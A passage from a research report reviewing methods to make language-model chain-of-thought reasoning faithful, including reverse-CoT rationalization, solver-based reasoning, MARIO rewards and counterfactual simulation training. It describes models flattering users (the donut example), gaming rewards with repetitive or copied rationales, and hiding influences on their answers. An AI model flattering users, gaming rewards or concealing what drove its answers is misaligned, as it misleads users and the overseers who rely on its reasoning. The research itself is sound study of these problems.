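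Counterfactual training also made the student easier to correct with a better rationale, which would be useful in practice. But the better rationales in this test came from a teacher that had seen the right answer, and a rationale that states the answer helps any student that reads it. The gain therefore doesn't show that the student can follow an argument to a conclusion that isn't stated.

### Training on rationales written from known answers

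Developers often have questions and good answers but no reasoning, so they ask a model to fill it in, as SCOTT's developers did. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that this teaches the wrong skill, because the teacher sees the answer while writing the reasoning and the student will have to reason without it.

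They measure the influence of the visible answer in three ways:

- **Lexical anchoring** is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning, leaving out words from the question.
- **Trajectory anchoring** is how much more certain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer.
- **Probabilistic anchoring** is how much the reasoning reduces the model's surprise at the answer.

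For the second measure, let H be the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely. Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning:

Trajectory anchoring = average over R of [H(next token | Q, earlier tokens) - H(next token | Q, A, earlier tokens)]

For the third, let ℓ be the average log-probability per token of the answer:

Probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(A | Q, R) - ℓ(A | Q)] / -ℓ(A | Q)

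If ℓ rises from -2 without the reasoning to -0.5 with it, the score is 0.75. Sound reasoning should also make its answer more probable, so a score is suspicious only if it is high compared with the scores of other reasoning for similar questions.

An obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues tried this, and also a more threatening version of the same instruction. Their own method, *structural skeleton-guided reasoning*, first has the teacher write an outline of steps such as planning, inference and checking. The outline says what each step is for but leaves out the results, as in "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full reasoning from the outline. These are the scores after adjustment to a common scale, where lower is better:

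| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the teacher to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but strengthened the answer's influence on each token. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so think of it more. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the scores would look the same if the instruction had some other effect on the style of the text.

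Training on such reasoning can make a model worse. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, before the training, and 33.3% after training on ordinary reasoning from known answers. It solved 40.0% after training with the outline method, and 44.2% with a version in which the teacher had itself been trained on outlines.

The visible answers probably don't explain the whole drop. The training questions came from a general chat site and included little mathematics of this kind, and even the best method left the model 26 points worse than before. A better control would train the same model on reasoning that a teacher wrote without seeing the answers. Peng and colleagues did compare the two kinds of reasoning on ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests. Ordinary reasoning from known answers scored 44.0, reasoning without them scored 45.2, and their best method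 scored 55.1.

These results also cast doubt on contrastive decoding, which selects the tokens that a visible answer makes more probable. Peng and colleagues treat a strong influence of the answer as a fault. They want a rationale that the student could have written before knowing the answer, whereas SCOTT's rationales are meant to support the answer. The rationale about the spine supports its answer, but someone who didn't know that answer might never have started with the spine.

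### Letting a solver compute the answer

The surest way to make an answer depend on written steps is to have ordinary software carry them out. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, have a language model translate the question into formal steps, from which a solver then computes the answer. For the cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6, the model could write:

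left = 23 - 20

total = left + 6

A program runs these lines and returns 9. If somebody changes the 20 to 10, it returns 19. Nobody needs to test whether the answer depends on the steps, because the program uses only those steps to compute it.

*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic problems and claims that the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In this report's terms, that condition concerns grounding more than faithfulness. Suppose the model translates the passage about Ada as "the museum opens every day". The solver will validly derive that she can visit on Monday. The answer is wrong, but the formal steps did produce it, and a reader can find the mistake by comparing them with the passage.

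A wrong translation can also give the right answer. LaMDA's formula for the ping-pong problem, for example, misdescribes the game, but a solver would still return the correct answer, 9.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the translation. A language model still chooses the formula, and a professor's suggested answer could influence that choice just as it influences an ordinary chain of thought. The model could even work backwards from the suggested answer to a formula that produces it. The solver would run that formula faithfully, and the steps would contain no trace of the suggestion.

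*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists further problems: small translation errors can have large effects, a translation can lose information that the solver needs, and the search for a solution can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity. LINC reduces translation errors by generating several translations and voting over the results. Many questions also have little to translate. A solver can use a pear's density to derive that it floats, but the language model has to supply the density, and the solver can't check it.

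### Rewarding several qualities at once

If a question doesn't suit a solver, developers can instead reward a model for writing good rationales. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, did this with MARIO, a method for a T5 model with about 700 million parameters. They first trained the model on GPT-3's rationales, keeping only those that had led GPT-3 to the right answer. They then scored its own output on four qualities:

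- **Plausibility** is the score that VERA, a model trained to judge commonsense statements, gives to the rationale.
- **Consistency** is P(right answer | question, rationale) - P(right answer | question), as estimated by two helper models.
- **Diversity** penalises repetition. It multiplies together the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are unique.
- **Correctness** is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

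The program sorts the outputs into groups by score and attaches a special token for each quality and group. The model learns which tokens go with which kind of output, so developers can ask for its best work by supplying the tokens for the highest scores. The table compares the model before and after this second stage, using the better of two versions of MARIO for each dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Plausibility | Consistency |
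|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6 → 65.1 | 0.33 → 0.39 | -0.02 → 0.04 |
| QuaRel | 77.0 → 79.9 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7 → 66.1 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.05 → 0.09 |
| NumerSense | 46.2 → 55.3 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| QASC | 58.6 → 60.2 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.19 → 0.19 |

Most annotators favoured only MARIO's rationale for 67% to 83% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The automatic scores improved much less, and consistency hardly changed on two of the five datasets.

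None of the four rewards measures faithfulness. The consistency score uses the correct answer rather than the model's answer. When the correct answer is "yes", a model that argues well for "yes" and then answers "no" still gets the full consistency score. A model that answers wrongly and gives a rationale that accurately shows why gets a low score. This makes sense for developers who want helpful explanations, but it discourages the rationales that would be most useful for finding a model's mistakes.

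Ramnath and colleagues also tried to reward factual correctness, with another language model as the judge. Their model learned to answer a question about whether a snow leopard can swim by writing "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true but useless. Adding the diversity reward discouraged this repetition, because the repeated sentence scores only 6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9, or about 0.22. The model then began to write incomplete rationales, such as a bare definition of hypothermia for a question about whether someone on Venus would be likely to get it.

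### Training reasoning models to disclose influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought for helping a reader predict the model's behaviour. In their main experiments, a question contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion. A second model, the simulator, reads the question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right:

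F = 1 if simulator(x, r, y, x') = y', and 0 otherwise

Here x is the question with the cue, r is the chain of thought, and y is the answer. The question without the cue is x', and the model's actual answer to it is y'. Unlike MARIO's score, this one compares the rationale with what the model does, whether or not its answer is right.

When a chain of thought fails the test, the model rewrites it to state that the cue influenced the answer. The model has up to ten attempts to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

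In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called this only a minor offence and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that people would normally consider this unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to her opinion, and then gave the same answer. The model flatters the user just as readily after training, but a reader can now see this.

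Training worked well for cues of this kind. On e-SNLI's underlying sentence pairs, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points. Prompting for faithful reasoning was much less effective. With Qwen3-235B, training beat the best prompt by 25 points on a score that combines detections and false alarms.

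The training also worked for cues that the model had not seen in training, but it did not produce a general ability to report influences. These are the main limits that Hase and Potts found:

- **Cues against an answer.** Some cues marked an option as incorrect instead of recommending one. Qwen3-235B's combined score for these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.
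- **Questions without cues.** When the simulator had to predict answers to related questions, such as one that asks for the least instead of the most, its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, the improvement came from more predictable answers and not from better reasoning.
- **Transfer between the two.** Training on cues did not help with related questions, or the reverse.

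The model may therefore have learned to recognise and mention a familiar type of influence. That would be useful for monitoring, but the model may not mention influences that look different from a professor's opinion, such as the patient's sex in a medical record or a name on a résumé.

### Rewards for reasoning that matters

Other recent work tries to correct the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the RFEval study found that such training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes adding rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that a reader can verify.

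Rewarding the text of a model's reasoning can encourage unfaithful explanations. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes evidence that the models developers use to score replies favour plausible but unfaithful explanations, because these scoring models lack information about what caused the answer. One remedy is to give the scoring model information about which factors influenced the answer inside the model that produced it.

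*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes a more direct reward. During training, the program deletes a random step from the reasoning, rewards the model if the answer changes, and penalises it if the answer stays the same. The paper reports 2.4 to 2.7 times less negative reward than with training for correctness alone. This shows that the models got better at the task they were rewarded for, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. The reward also penalises useful redundancy. If a model solves an equation and then checks the result, deleting the check shouldn't change the answer. Being able to recover from a missing step also makes a model more reliable.

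*Faithfulness as Information Flow* trains models so that the information deciding the answer must pass through the chain of thought instead of going directly from the prompt to the answer. The paper describes its results as promising. Its aim is close to that of the strict pipeline, but the information can still pass through the text without any mention of its source, as in nudged reasoning.

Combining rewards for faithfulness and accuracy has problems too. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images, rewarding a model only if its answer was right and its chain of thought supported that answer. This kept the reasoning and answers consistent, but some of the training prompts included a correct caption or correct reasoning, and the models learned to follow such text instead of learning to tell good reasoning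 from bad. A rationale copied from a supplied caption can agree with the answer and even determine it, so a model could earn the same reward by copying as by looking at the image.
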